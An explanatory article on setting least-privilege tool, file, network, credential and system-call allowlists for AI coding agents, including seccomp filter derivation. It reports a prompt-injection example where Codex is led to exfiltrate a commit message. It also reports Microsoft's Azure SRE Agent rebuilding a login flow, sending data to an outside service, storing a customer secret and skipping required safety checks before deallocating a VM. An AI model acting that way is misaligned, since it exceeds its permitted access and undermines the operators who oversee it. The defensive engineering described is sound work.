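# Setting least-privilege system-call and tool allowlists for AI agents with open-ended tasks

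## What an agent's allowlist limits, and why its contents are not known in advance

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in a loop, choosing actions and reading their results. Coding agents edit files, run programs and sometimes use the internet, often on their user's own machine. An allowlist specifies what an agent may do and blocks everything else. A tool allowlist covers the functions and commands the agent may request, while a system-call allowlist covers the requests that programs started by the agent may make to the operating-system kernel. Both apply the principle of least privilege, that a program should have only the permissions its job requires.

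Much of the work people give to agents is open-ended, meaning that nobody can list the necessary actions before the work starts. Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test in a Python repository. The agent begins with files already on the machine, then finds that the test depends on a newer version of a library, which it would have to download from the internet. Whoever wrote the allowlist had no particular reason to permit a download.

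### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that OpenAI's coding agent Codex runs. A surrounding program, the harness, assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model. The model may return a final answer, which ends the loop. Otherwise it returns a tool call, which is a request to run a named function or command with given arguments. The harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

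Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* traces a short session in which a user asks the model to fix the failing tests in `auth.ts`. The model calls a shell tool to run the test suite, which reports three failures. It then reads the source file and the test file, edits the source, runs the tests again and reports that they pass. The model chose to run the test command and read the test file, though the user's request mentioned neither.

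The model only proposes actions, and the harness can refuse them. After a refusal, the model receives a rejection message instead of the tool's output and, according to Anthropic, typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. An ordinary program often crashes after an unexpected refusal, but an agent may try another approach that needs different permissions.

### From a tool call to the kernel

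Codex's shell tool takes a command, a working directory and a time limit. In the example task, the model might emit a call to that tool with the command `python -m pytest tests/test_export.py`. At this stage the call is only text. On Linux, what follows runs roughly like this:

1. The harness parses the text, checks it against whatever rules apply to the tool, and asks the kernel for a new process with `clone`.
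2. The new process loads the Python interpreter in place of its own code with `execve`.
3. The interpreter finds and opens the test file, the repository's modules and the installed libraries with `openat`, and loads their contents with `read` and `mmap`.
4. The test runner prints its result with `write`. The harness collects that output and adds it to the prompt.

The names in code type in these steps are system calls. The Linux man-pages' *syscalls(2)* defines the system call as "the fundamental interface between an application and the Linux kernel", and notes that programs generally reach it through library wrapper functions. So neither the model nor the developer writes these calls out. If the command had been `pip install`, the list would also have included `socket` and `connect`, which open a network connection.

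A few tool calls produce many system calls. *AgentBouncer* (2026) describes a defence in which a language model decides whether to allow an agent's system calls. It reports an average of 28,164 decisions for one software-repair task with no attack under way, before the defence applies any ready-made profile or reuses earlier decisions. At the measured 3.3 seconds per decision, the model would need about 25 hours for the task.

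Tool-call rules and system-call rules use different information. A rule on tool calls can distinguish `pytest` from `pip`, but it can't control what the Python code does once it is running. The kernel can stop any process from opening a network connection, even if the command looked harmless, but it has no record of what the connection was for. A seccomp filter, the Linux rule set that allows or refuses a process's system calls, checks the call's number and simple argument values.

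Some tools never pass through the agent's shell. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. According to its *Architecture overview*, the agent's application sends a server the request `tools/list`, receives each tool's name, description and input format, and runs a tool with `tools/call`. The server may be a program on the same machine or a remote service. A remote server runs under another machine's kernel, where a local system-call filter has no effect. Even a local server may run outside the agent's sandbox, which limits the files and network a process can reach. Bolin writes that Codex's sandbox covers only Codex's own shell tool, and that MCP tools have to enforce their own guardrails.

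*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 tools in public MCP repositories, all created between November 2024 and February 2026. A server can change its list of tools while an agent is connected to that server. If an allowlist names the server rather than individual tools, the agent's permissions grow whenever the server's operator adds a tool, and the person who wrote the allowlist may never find out.

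### Least privilege and default denial

Allowlists rest on two principles that Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. The first is that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The second, default denial, is that access should be denied unless someone has granted it. A denylist does the reverse and allows anything its author did not think to block.

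Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026) quote both principles in *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* and argue that coding agents routinely reverse the default of denying access. An installed agent has its user's access to files, credentials and the network, and it reads text from repositories and issue trackers that anyone may have written. In the researchers' tests, a fixed list of forbidden text patterns blocked 44% of attacks. They used their own test cases to promote a rival design, so the exact figure deserves little weight. But the weakness is to be expected from the reasoning behind default denial, because an attacker can rewrite a command in a form that no pattern matches.

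Product settings do not always follow the textbook meaning of "allowlist". In Anthropic's development kit for agents, the option `allowed_tools` lists the tools that can run without a permission request. Other tools remain available but require permission, and in the default mode the kit denies these requests if the developer has supplied no function to answer them. The list therefore works as a true allowlist in an unattended run, but when somebody is there to answer, it only determines which tools can skip the request.

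### Three sources of harm

An agent can do damage by mistake, even without an attacker. It may delete a directory it mistook for a build cache, or upgrade a library in an environment that other projects share. GitHub's *Customize the agent firewall* gives "surprising behavior" from its coding agent as one reason to restrict internet access, since such behavior could send code or other sensitive information to a remote location.

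GitHub's other reason is malicious instructions. Prompt injection is text planted in material the agent reads that makes it follow an attacker's instructions. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* gives a small example in which the planted text is a request for Codex to run a script and report the output. Codex fetches and runs the script, which uses `git` and `curl`, two common developer programs, to send the last commit message to the attacker's server.

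Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that an agent can't ignore every instruction it reads, because it has to follow some of them, such as those in the documentation of a tool it is about to use. They compare this to a program that loads new code while running. Web browsers face that problem with every page, and deal with it by confining the page's code and restricting what it can reach. The authors find a breach of least privilege in several of the eleven real attacks they examine, including attacks on Microsoft Copilot and the code editor Cursor. Nearly all of them also involved data flowing where it should not have, so tighter permissions would have been only part of the defence.

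Harm can also come from malicious code inside a harmless-looking command, and the model may have done nothing wrong. Running a test suite executes whatever the repository contains, and installing a Python package can execute build code written by its publisher. Hegelich and colleagues recount the October 2026 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, which affected about $6.34 billion. The attackers first replaced a developer's copy of `pyenv`, a program for switching between versions of Python, with a trojaned one. Checking the name `pyenv` on a command line would not have revealed the substitution. The attackers then moved through an internal AI tool to compromise two more engineers, and eventually reached the service that signs transactions.

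### Missing and excess permissions

Saltzer and Schroeder define a permission as "a particular form of allowed access", so that reading a file and writing to it count separately. Let *N* be the set of permissions that a run of the agent needs, and *A* the set that the agent holds. Two differences between the sets then matter:

- Missing permissions: *N* minus *A*, what the task needs and the agent lacks.
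- Excess permissions: *A* minus *N*, what the agent holds and the task does not need.

If an agent lacks a permission it needs, it fails or takes a detour, which makes more work for the user. An excess permission is easy to overlook because it causes no problems as long as all goes well. But it enlarges the attack surface, the set of operations an attacker could use after gaining influence over the agent or a program it runs. Some attack surface remains even after all excess permissions are removed. For example, an agent that must edit the repository to fix a test can also, under an attacker's influence, write a back door into it.

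The best that least privilege can offer is *A* = *N*. The trouble is that *N* is known only when the run ends. If *N*<sub>t</sub> stands for the permissions that the run has called for by step *t*, then

*N*<sub>0</sub> ⊆ *N*<sub>1</sub> ⊆ … ⊆ *N*,

and anyone who fixes *A* at the start is guessing at the last set in the chain from the first.

*N* also depends partly on *A*, because an agent that cannot download a library may rewrite the code to do without it and so need different permissions. Since more than one set of permissions can suffice for the same task, there may be no single smallest set to aim at. How finely permissions are divided also matters. If "network access" is a single permission, an agent that needs one host must be given access to all of them. Listing each host separately can reduce the excess, but whoever writes the list then has more chances to leave something out.

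### Why an ordinary program has more stable needs

Kerrisk (2023) explains in *Using seccomp to limit the kernel attack surface* that Linux has roughly 400 system calls and that most programs use only a small subset of them. A call outside that subset may be a sign that someone has compromised the program. This inference works because the code stays the same. A web server that handled requests yesterday without loading a kernel module should not need to load one today, and the set of calls it needs, *N*, changes mainly when its developers release a new version.

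The same holds for permissions at a higher level. Christodorescu and colleagues compare agents with Android apps. A developer builds an app for a fixed set of tasks and declares the permissions it needs, and an analyst can check that declaration against the code. An agent has "no fixed program to analyze", since it in effect writes many programs as it goes. In their example, an agent that controls a web browser has to post a comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing code. It needs to open that issue and write in its comment box, and should have access to nothing else in GitLab. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different permissions. By then it has read text that an attacker might have planted, so its own judgment of what it needs is no longer safe to rely on.

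The harness is an ordinary program with fairly stable needs, but the needs of the code it launches vary. A Python interpreter needs whatever its script needs, and the agent may have written that script a second earlier.

The system calls an agent needs probably change less than the files and hosts it needs. Very different Python scripts open, read and write files through the same few system calls. A new need in the middle of a run tends to be for a particular file or host.

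### The example task at the start and after the discovery

The developer asks the agent to fix the failing test in `tests/test_export.py`. The agent runs the test, which fails because the repository's code passes an argument that the installed version of a library does not accept. The library's changelog, on disk beside it, shows that the argument was added in a later version.

Up to this point a common default is enough. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex on a user's machine can in its automatic mode read files, make edits and run commands in the working directory, without network access. The upgrade calls for more:

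| Kind of permission | Needed at the start | Needed after the discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Read and edit files, run `pytest` | Run `pip install` for one library |
| Files | Read the repository, the interpreter and the installed libraries; write to the repository and a temporary directory | Write to the directory that holds the installed libraries |
| Network | None | Look up and contact the public Python package index and its file host |
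| Credentials | None | None, because the index is public |
| System calls | Start processes; open, read and write files | `socket`, `connect` and related calls |

Even the right-hand column may change, because the new version may require newer versions of other libraries, or may come only as source code, in which case the agent also needs a compiler. During a setup phase with network access, Codex's cloud service installs the dependencies the user has specified, then takes the agent offline by default. This works only for libraries that someone knew to specify in advance.

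A ready-made list of hosts would supply the missing permission but also allow much more than the task needs. The preset in OpenAI's *Internet access* contains about seventy domains for many programming languages, including `github.com` and `azure.com`, where anyone can open an account and receive data. The Python entry in NVIDIA's *Default Policy Reference* for an agent sandbox is much narrower, but it allows `github.com` as well as the package index `pypi.org` and its file host `files.pythonhosted.org`. The last two are enough to install an ordinary prebuilt library.

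The agent could also avoid the download by changing the repository's code so that it no longer passes the new argument. The test might then pass with only the permissions in the first column. However, the developer might not accept that fix, because the argument may serve a purpose that the test does not check.

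## Choosing where to set each limit: tools, files, network, credentials or system calls

To keep the agent in the example from downloading a library, an administrator could withhold the shell tool, refuse commands that begin with `pip install`, block the system calls that open connections, or send all traffic through a proxy that refuses unknown hosts. Withholding the shell would also prevent the agent from running the tests, and the command rule wouldn't stop a download started by the test code. Each option relies on different information, and each allows or blocks other things besides the download.

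### Tools and their arguments

The first limit to apply is the list of tools that the harness offers the model. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a deny rule that names a whole tool keeps the tool's description out of the model's context. This works well for a tool with one narrow function but badly for the shell, which can do most of what the other tools do. Anthropic warns that restricting Claude Code's web-fetching tool does not prevent network access while the shell remains available.

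Rules can also depend on a call's arguments, which the harness has in full before anything runs. In Claude Code, deny rules can match a named parameter of a built-in tool, but not a nested field. Claude Code has no general allow rules of this kind, because one acceptable value doesn't show that the whole call is safe. For MCP servers, a rule such as `mcp__github__get_*` allows every tool from one server whose name begins with `get_`. But the server's operator chose those names, so the rule doesn't guarantee that the tools only read data.

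### Command text

Rules that match the text of a shell command are easy to read and can distinguish test commands from install commands. But Anthropic and *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) both warn that such matching is not a dependable boundary.

Command rules can also be too broad. In a Claude Code rule, the words before the first `*` set the limit, so `git log *` allows one subcommand and `git *` allows them all. A rule that allows an interpreter, such as `python *`, allows nearly anything, because the agent can write the script that the interpreter runs. A rule for `pytest` is also broader than it looks, because the agent can edit the tests.

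These rules also don't apply to what a script does while it runs. For example, Claude Code's deny rules for files cover its own file tools and the shell's common file commands, but not a Python script that opens a file itself. The operating system therefore has to enforce any limit on the test code.

### System calls

The kernel enforces a seccomp filter, so the filter applies even to code that nobody has examined. According to rahalkar.dev's *Seccomp-BPF*, the filter receives the call's number, the processor architecture, the address of the instruction that made the call, and up to six integer arguments. If an argument is text, the program passes the memory address where the text begins (a pointer), and the filter cannot read what is stored there.

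The call `openat` takes a file name as a pointer, and a seccomp filter receives only the memory address. The filter therefore cannot distinguish opening `tests/test_export.py` from opening a private SSH key. Python cannot run without `openat`, and once the filter allows it, the script can open every file that no other limit protects. `connect` also takes its destination as a pointer, so a seccomp filter can block all connections but cannot allow some hosts and block others.

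A system-call filter can check plain numeric arguments, so it can, for example, allow `write` only to a program's standard output and error streams. It is best used to block operations that no version of the task should need, such as mounting a file system or loading a kernel module.

### File paths

Landlock is a Linux kernel feature that can restrict which directories a process may read or write, and using it doesn't require administrator rights. The restriction applies whichever program opens the file, so it would stop the test code from reading the SSH key. Mounts can do much the same. On Linux, Claude Code and Codex both use bubblewrap, a tool that gives a process its own view of the file system, in which a directory can be read-only or missing.

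A path rule applies regardless of what a process writes or why, so a rule that lets the process repair a source file also lets it add a back door to that file.

Read permissions are often broader than users might expect. Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read almost the entire computer by default, including credential files, and Anthropic supplies no built-in list of credentials to block. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a stricter beta option for Codex that lets a user deny access to the whole disk, then grant access to the workspace and the minimal set of paths common tools need.

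Write permissions can have effects after the run, because a developer may later execute a file outside the sandbox that the agent wrote inside it. OpenAI gives build steps, package-manager hooks and shell startup files as examples. Claude Code and Codex both keep some files read-only inside a writable repository. Claude Code protects its own settings and hooks, because a command that edited them could grant itself more permissions. Codex protects its `.codex` directory and `.git`.

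In the example, the usual write permission already covers the upgrade if the repository contains a virtual environment, a separate set of libraries for one project. But if several projects share the library directory, write access to it lets the installation change code that all of them run.

### Network hosts

Landlock's network rules apply to TCP ports rather than hosts and, according to Wang and Zheng, do not cover other protocols such as UDP. Since nearly all websites use port 443, allowing that port would give the agent access to most of the web. A supervisor that can read the destination of a `connect` call gets the IP address and port, but not the URL or the data sent. Many sites can share one IP address, so allowing the agent to reach a trusted service may also let it reach an attacker's site.

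A proxy can filter by hostname instead. On Linux, Claude Code runs each sandboxed command in a network namespace, a private network environment with no outside connection. The command can reach the internet only through a proxy, which checks the requested hostname. By default the proxy does not decrypt the traffic, so it cannot check the rest of the web address or the contents. A rule that allows Python's public package hosts therefore allows every package on them, including malicious ones.

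Sandlock, Wang and Zheng's Linux sandbox, can also restrict web requests by method and path. For encrypted traffic, the user has to make the confined program trust a certificate from the sandbox so that the sandbox's proxy can decrypt the request. The proxy then handles passwords and private data in readable form, which makes it a more valuable target.

Limiting network access through a proxy can also break programs in ways that allowing more hosts won't fix. Most database drivers and plain `ssh` ignore proxy settings, so they fail in Claude Code's sandbox even if the user has allowed the host. Anthropic suggests running such a command outside the sandbox, but it then has no network or file limits, so a user who needed to give a program access to one database has let it do everything the user can do.

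The default scope of network access also matters. In Codex's permission profiles, enabling the network without listing any domains gives a previously offline agent unrestricted network access.

File and network limits depend on each other. Without network limits, a compromised agent could send out any secret it can read. If only its network access is limited, it could get around that limit by changing a program that later runs with network access.

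### Fixed rules and decisions during the run

Some limits depend on facts that exist only once a command is running, so Wang and Zheng separate them from the fixed parts of the policy. Before a command starts, Sandlock turns the fixed parts (readable and writable paths, TCP ports and forbidden system calls) into Landlock and seccomp rules, which the kernel enforces without help.

A separate supervisor process makes the remaining decisions, such as whether a connection goes to an allowed host, whether a web request uses an allowed path, and what to do when a new program starts. Seccomp can pause a system call and hand it to the supervisor. For a connection, the supervisor copies the destination, checks the copy and connects with that copy, so the program cannot substitute another address after the check. If Sandlock cannot decide safely, it refuses the operation.

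Wang and Zheng give the example of `npm install`, which installs JavaScript packages. The command needs network access and write access to the package directory, but the tests that follow should have neither. The application running the sandbox can withdraw network access when the test program starts.

In the Python example the order is reversed, and the need for a download appears after the first test. Withdrawing permissions does not help there, but Sandlock can confine each command separately. The harness could run `pip install` under a separate policy and keep every test run offline.

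The overhead appears small. Wang and Zheng measured about 5 milliseconds of extra startup time per command. When the supervisor handled the network calls, a short exchange of messages took about 35 microseconds longer, which hardly matters for a download. `pytest` ran unmodified once they had granted the temporary directories it needed, and all ten of their checks on allowed and forbidden operations gave the intended result. But they designed those checks themselves and did not test an agent on real tasks, so how many tasks such policies would break is unknown.

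### Credentials

A list of allowed hosts gives little protection to a credential, because a thief will often want to use it at a host the agent needs, such as GitHub for a stolen GitHub token. The limit therefore has to apply to what the token permits, or to whether the agent's environment holds it. A service that receives a valid token can check the identity and the requested operation, but not whether the request came from the user or from planted text. Surapani and colleagues connect this to the "confused deputy" problem, in which an intermediary uses authority that the original requester may not have.

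Microsoft rebuilt its Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in cloud systems, partly because of such problems. In an August 2026 article, Microsoft recounts four incidents, none of which involved an attacker:

- The agent's GitHub token expired during a test. The agent read the harness's source code, reconstructed the login procedure and prompted a researcher to complete it. It then saved the new tokens to disk.
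- Asked to interpret a screenshot without an image tool, the agent uploaded the test image to a free text-recognition service.
- During an investigation, the agent came across a secret in a customer's repository. It copied the secret into its report and its stored memory, along with an instruction not to use it.
- The agent had instructions to make five safety checks before deallocating a virtual machine. The logging service failed after the third, and the agent went ahead because the situation resembled an earlier one.

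Microsoft then kept the harness and the platform's credentials in a trusted runtime and moved code written by the model into a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel. A program inside the microVM, such as `git`, requests a credential in the usual way and receives a placeholder. A proxy outside the microVM replaces the placeholder with a real, short-lived credential only once, and only for a single tool call, destination and operation.

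This separation deals with the first incident and, if the network rules are strict, the second. The third is harder because the agent received the secret as ordinary data in a file it had reason to read. Microsoft is still piloting a filter that removes secrets from tool output before the model receives it. In the fourth incident, the agent had the authority to deallocate the machine and misjudged when to use it, so tighter credentials would not have helped. For now, the agent can read without asking, needs approval for changes and cannot delete anything.

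Microsoft gives no measurements of how well the new design works. The article says that the boundary denies outbound traffic by default, but a June 2026 copy of Microsoft's network documentation lists "Unrestricted" as the default mode, so an administrator who wants the boundary in the article should check that setting. The article also describes gaps, including one that let the agent carry out an action blocked in one tool through another route that skipped the check. Microsoft has since closed that gap, but a limit set separately in each tool can always miss a route.

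Customers can also give the credentials fewer permissions. Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent* describes a "Reader" level for diagnosis, where the agent must request temporary elevation before taking action.

Claude Code has a similar placeholder system for commands run on the user's own machine. Its proxy must decrypt traffic to replace the placeholder with the real credential. If the user names no destination for a credential, the proxy supplies it to every host on the allowlist, so a credential meant for one service may need its own, shorter list.

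### Sandbox and approval rules in Claude Code and Codex

Both coding agents separate the sandbox, which limits what a command can reach while it runs, from the approval rules, which determine whether the command may run without someone's consent.

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. According to Anthropic's November 2026 documentation, new interactive sessions normally start in auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions before they run. Someone who changes no settings therefore has this review but no operating-system boundary around the agent's commands.

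Claude Code's sandbox, when enabled, covers shell commands and the processes they start. The file and web tools run outside it and follow permission rules, while local MCP servers run with the user's full access. Blocking a directory only in the sandbox settings therefore doesn't block it for the file-reading tool.

Allow rules can also weaken the sandbox. If a command fails inside it, Claude may try to run the command again outside, and an allow rule that matches the command approves the retry without a prompt. A user who adds the rule `pip install *` to avoid repeated prompts may therefore also let an installation run without file and network limits. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false turns off these retries. The `failIfUnavailable` setting makes Claude Code exit if the sandbox cannot start. Without this setting, Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed.

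Codex's sandbox is on by default and blocks network access. According to OpenAI, a separate approval policy determines when Codex must ask permission to go beyond the sandbox's limits.

The word "allow" in Codex's command rules can be misleading. OpenAI's *Rules* defines it as permission to run a matching command outside the sandbox without a prompt. An allow rule for `pytest` would be a mistake in the example, because the tests already run inside the sandbox and the rule would give their code much wider access. OpenAI's *Auto-review* recommends precise command prefixes, such as `cargo test`, which runs Rust tests. But a precise prefix does little to limit a command that executes whatever code the repository contains. The same guide also recommends adding narrow writable directories, which is safer because the command stays in the sandbox.

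Codex's newer permission profiles put file and network rules in one policy, but they do not govern MCP servers or app connectors. They also do not combine with the older sandbox settings. If any loaded configuration file contains `sandbox_mode`, Codex normally uses those settings and ignores the profile.

### Assigning the example task's needs

In the example, only the installation needs the network or a writable library directory. Sandlock can grant both to a single command. In auto mode, Claude Code can give one command access to network hosts, but its writable directories apply to every sandboxed command.

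| Need | Main layer | Limit to set | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the shell and edit files | Tool list | Offer those tools and leave out unrelated MCP servers | Anything the shell can do inside the sandbox |
| Read and change the repository | File paths | Allow writes there and in a temporary directory; keep the agent's settings read-only | Harmful changes to the source code |
| Run `pytest` | File paths and network | Keep it in the sandbox, offline; use a command rule only to skip the prompt | Any action by the test code within those limits |
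| Read the interpreter and libraries | File paths | Allow reading only | Reading any secrets stored there |
| Install the newer library | File paths | Make the library directory writable for the installation alone | New code that the developer may later run outside the sandbox |
| Download the library | Network proxy | Allow `pypi.org` and `files.pythonhosted.org` for the installation alone | Downloading any package on those hosts |
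| Work without credentials | Credentials | Remove tokens from the environment and block credential files | Reading secrets in the repository itself |
| Start processes, open files and connect | System calls | Allow the calls that Python and `pip` use; refuse mounting and kernel modules | Using allowed calls on any file or host that the other layers permit |

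## Deriving a system-call filter

Most research on deriving filters has focused on programs with fixed code, such as web servers, databases and command-line tools. Deriving a filter for an agent that can run any program is much harder, although the kernel applies the filter in the same way.

### A filter that allows four calls

In 2020, DeMarinis, Williams-King and colleagues, in *sysfilter*, presented a tool that derives filters for Linux programs. One of their examples allows only `read`, `write`, `exit` and `rt_sigreturn`, which a program uses to resume its work after handling a signal. The filter has ten instructions. In words, they are:

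```
 1  load the processor architecture
 2  if it is not x86-64, go to 10
 3  load the system-call number
 4  if it is in the range reserved for x32 programs, go to 10
 5  if it is 0 (read), go to 9
 6  if it is 1 (write), go to 9
 7  if it is 15 (rt_sigreturn), go to 9
 8  if it is 60 (exit), go to 9; otherwise go to 10
 9  allow the call
10  kill the process
```

The kernel runs these instructions from the top each time the process makes a system call. If the process calls `write`, line 6 matches and the kernel carries out the call. If it calls `socket` (number 41), nothing matches, and the kernel kills the process without creating a socket.

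Line 2 matters because the same number can stand for different calls. On x86-64, number 102 is `getuid`, which only returns the user's ID. A 64-bit program can also make calls through the older 32-bit interface, where number 102 is `socketcall`, which gives access to the network. Without line 2, a filter that allowed `getuid` would let an attacker open connections.

Line 10 could return an error instead of killing the process. This often suits an agent better, because the command can report "Operation not permitted" and the model can try something else. The checks add little overhead. In DeMarinis and colleagues' tests with the Nginx web server, throughput fell by at most 6% when the kernel compiled the filter to machine code.

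### Static analysis

Static analysis derives the list of calls from the program's code without running it. The tool in *sysfilter* works on compiled programs and proceeds as follows:

1. It collects the program file, the shared libraries that the file names, and the libraries that those name in turn. The user has to add any library that the program chooses only while running.
2. It builds a call graph, a map of which functions can call which others. It starts from the functions that run when the program starts and exits, and follows every call to a fixed address.
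3. It adds the possible targets of indirect calls, in which the program reads the address of the next function from memory. The tool usually can't tell which address will be there, so it adds every function whose address appears anywhere in the code or data, and everything those functions call.
4. It removes a function again if only unreachable code uses its address, and repeats this until it finds nothing more to remove.
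5. It looks for system-call instructions in the remaining functions and works backwards from each one to find the call's number, which is usually a constant loaded just before.
6. It turns the list of numbers into a filter like the one above.

Indirect calls are the main reason static analysis allows too many system calls. DeMarinis and colleagues illustrate this with a program of eleven functions. Two of them, `f6` and `f7`, appear only in an array that no reachable code uses. If the program file still contains its symbols, which give the names and sizes of such arrays, the tool can discard both functions and keeps five of the eleven. Without symbols, it must also keep `f6`, `f7` and a function that `f7` calls, so the filter allows system calls the program can never make. Static analysis also counts code for features the user has switched off.

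The resulting filters were still much narrower than the full set of 347 system calls that Linux offered on x86-64 at the time. Across about 30,000 programs from the Debian distribution, the median filter allowed 90 calls and the largest allowed 215. Even the filter for `/bin/false`, which only reports failure, allowed 40, because the code that loads the program's libraries counts too. The researchers also ran about 38,500 tests on 411 filtered programs, and all of them passed. However, they left out tests that made a program run arbitrary other programs, which is much of what a coding agent does.

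*Automating Seccomp Filter Generation for Linux Applications* (Canella, Werner and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar system called Chestnut. It has one analyser built into a compiler, for programs with available source code, and another for compiled programs. The compiler version assumes that an indirect call can reach any function with a matching type signature. This adds about 8 seconds to Nginx's build time, whereas an earlier method lengthened the build from 1 minute to 83 minutes. But `read` and `write` have the same signature, so a program that needs only one of them may be allowed both.

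Canella and colleagues tested Chestnut on 18 programs under Linux 5.0, which had 349 system calls. On average, the compiler method blocked 302 calls (86.5%) and the binary analysis blocked 288 (82.5%). They also checked the filters against 175 known kernel vulnerabilities. On average, a filter blocked a call that an attacker would need for over 61% of them.

These averages overstate how well the filters protect the programs that agents commonly run. Ten of the 18 programs were tiny tools from BusyBox, a collection of basic Unix commands, and none of them needed more than 25 system calls by the compiler method. For the eight larger programs, which included `git`, Redis and Nginx, the filters covered only 38% of the vulnerabilities with the compiler method and 36% with the binary analysis.

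Chestnut's evaluation also gives an idea of how much static analysis can overestimate the system calls a program needs. For the PDF tool `mutool`, the compiler method allowed 61 calls, while test runs used 16. At most 45 of the allowed calls were unnecessary, because the test runs may not have reached every feature.

Static analysis can also leave out calls that a program needs. Chestnut's binary analysis missed 13 calls that the database SQLite made in tests. Canella and colleagues also tried *sysfilter* on statically linked programs, which contain their libraries and fell outside the tool's stated requirements. It found only 12 calls for Redis because its pruning step had removed the program's `main` function. A filter derived by static analysis therefore needs a test run before use.

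### Tracing

Tracing derives the list from what the program does when it runs:

1. Set up the program as it will run in practice, with the same libraries and configuration, and start it under a tracer such as `strace`.
2. Run its test suite or a sample of ordinary work. The tracer must follow any processes that the program starts.
3. Collect the number of every system call and remove duplicates.
4. Build a filter from the list and run the same work again with the filter switched on.

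Kubernetes' *Restrict a Container's Syscalls with seccomp* describes how to derive a filter for a container. An administrator first applies a profile that only logs system calls and later writes a narrower one.

The trace and the filter should start at the same point. In *SysComb*, Rossi, Abbadini and colleagues (2026) report that `strace` starts before the program has loaded, so its list includes calls needed only for loading. Their own tracer starts at the program's entry point and gives shorter lists, but a filter made from such a list would break the program if it were installed before loading finished.

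Tracing allows too little because it records only the calls made during the chosen runs. A program may make a different call when the disk is full or when a user turns on an option. *SysPart* (Rajagopalan, Kleftogiorgos and colleagues, 2023) reports that the Apache web server may need 14 more system calls for encrypted connections, which a trace without encryption would miss. Test suites leave similar gaps. The suite that Canella and colleagues used for the video tool FFmpeg ran 59.3% of FFmpeg's lines.

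Updates can also make a complete trace out of date. Since version 2.34, the common C library glibc has started threads and processes with `clone3` rather than the older `clone`. A profile traced with an earlier version could therefore break programs whose own code has not changed.

The traced run must also be free of attacks, or the filter will allow the attacker's calls. If the trace comes from an agent's past sessions, someone has to check what the agent ran in them.

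### Combining the two methods

Let *S* be the calls found by static analysis, *D* those found by tracing, and *G* those the program needs. If the traced runs were legitimate, *D* lies within *G*. *S* usually contains calls outside *G* and may miss some inside it. A filter that allows *S* ∪ *D* is therefore less likely to break the program than one built from either list alone, but it also allows every unneeded call in *S*. Chestnut's optional tracing phase adds calls that its static analysis missed. It can also remove calls that never occurred in the trace, but this may block calls that the program needs and the traced runs didn't make.

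The calls in *S* but not in *D* are doubtful, and a system can treat them differently while the program runs. *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (Zhan, Yu and colleagues, 2025; journal version 2022) uses the static list as the filter. When the program makes a suspicious call, the kernel also compares the chain of functions that led to it with the call graph, and refuses the call if the chain is not in the graph.

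Better tests would shrink the set of doubtful calls, and two groups presented posters in 2026 on using language models to write them. In *Poster*, Ahn, Kim and colleagues give a model the program's documentation and users' questions from the programming site Stack Overflow. The model proposes scenarios, varies them and writes test programs. The system runs the programs under a tracer and merges the recorded calls with a static list. The number of tests ranged from 5,179 for the cache server Memcached to 114,718 for the database PostgreSQL.

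The poster compares the traces with Chestnut's lists, and with a preliminary reference set for the same programs. To make the reference set, the researchers are working out by hand where the indirect calls in the C library lead. These are the results for programs that use the small C library musl:

| Program | Calls in the reference set | Calls recorded by the generated tests | Calls allowed by Chestnut | Recorded calls that Chestnut missed |
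|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redis | 80 | 67 | 87 | 12 |
| Nginx | 99 | 71 | 123 | 4 |
| Memcached | 81 | 44 | 98 | 3 |
| Apache | 56 | 56 | 94 | 3 |
| PostgreSQL | 100 | 92 | 113 | 11 |

In all five programs, the generated tests found calls that Chestnut had missed. For Memcached, however, thousands of tests recorded only 44 calls, against 81 in the reference set. The two counts are not perfectly comparable, because the traces came from containers and the reference set from stand-alone programs. Even so, running many tests doesn't guarantee a complete trace.

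Vo and Liljestrand, in *AI-assisted sandboxing container policy generation*, follow a similar procedure. Their model extracts a program's features from its documentation and writes scripts that cover normal use, errors and simultaneous requests. If a script fails, the model gets up to three attempts to repair it. For PostgreSQL, 439 scripts led to a 155-call profile that blocked 24 of 25 attacks.

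Ahn and colleagues recorded only 92 or 93 calls for PostgreSQL, depending on the C library, even though they ran over 250 times as many tests. Vo and Liljestrand include the container's start-up in their trace, which may explain part of the difference. They plan to run 20% of the tests with the filter on to check that a profile doesn't break anything. If those tests also helped to produce the profile, they can't reveal a call that none of them triggered.

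### Why an installed filter can only tighten

A process can add a second filter to the first but cannot remove either. The kernel runs all of them on every call and applies the strictest result. If the filters allow the sets *A*<sub>1</sub>, *A*<sub>2</sub>, …, *A*<sub>k</sub>, the process can use only

*A*<sub>1</sub> ∩ *A*<sub>2</sub> ∩ … ∩ *A*<sub>k</sub>,

and each new filter leaves this set the same or makes it smaller. Any process that it starts inherits the filters, and so does any program that it loads in place of itself. Without this rule, an attacker who took over a process could simply switch the filter off, or start another program that had none.

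The rule causes trouble when one program starts another. In an example from DeMarinis and colleagues, the first program needs 4 calls, including `execve` to start the second, and the second needs 16. If the first runs under a filter for only its own 4 calls, the second inherits that filter and can't open a file. Since the two programs have 2 calls in common, the first must start with a filter that allows 4 + 16 − 2 = 18 calls. The second could then add a filter that allows only its 16, but the first has to keep all 18 for as long as it may need to start the second.

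Chestnut ran into this problem with `git diff` and `git log`, which start another program to show their output page by page. That program made system calls that the filter for `git` did not allow, so the commands failed until the researchers added them to the filter.

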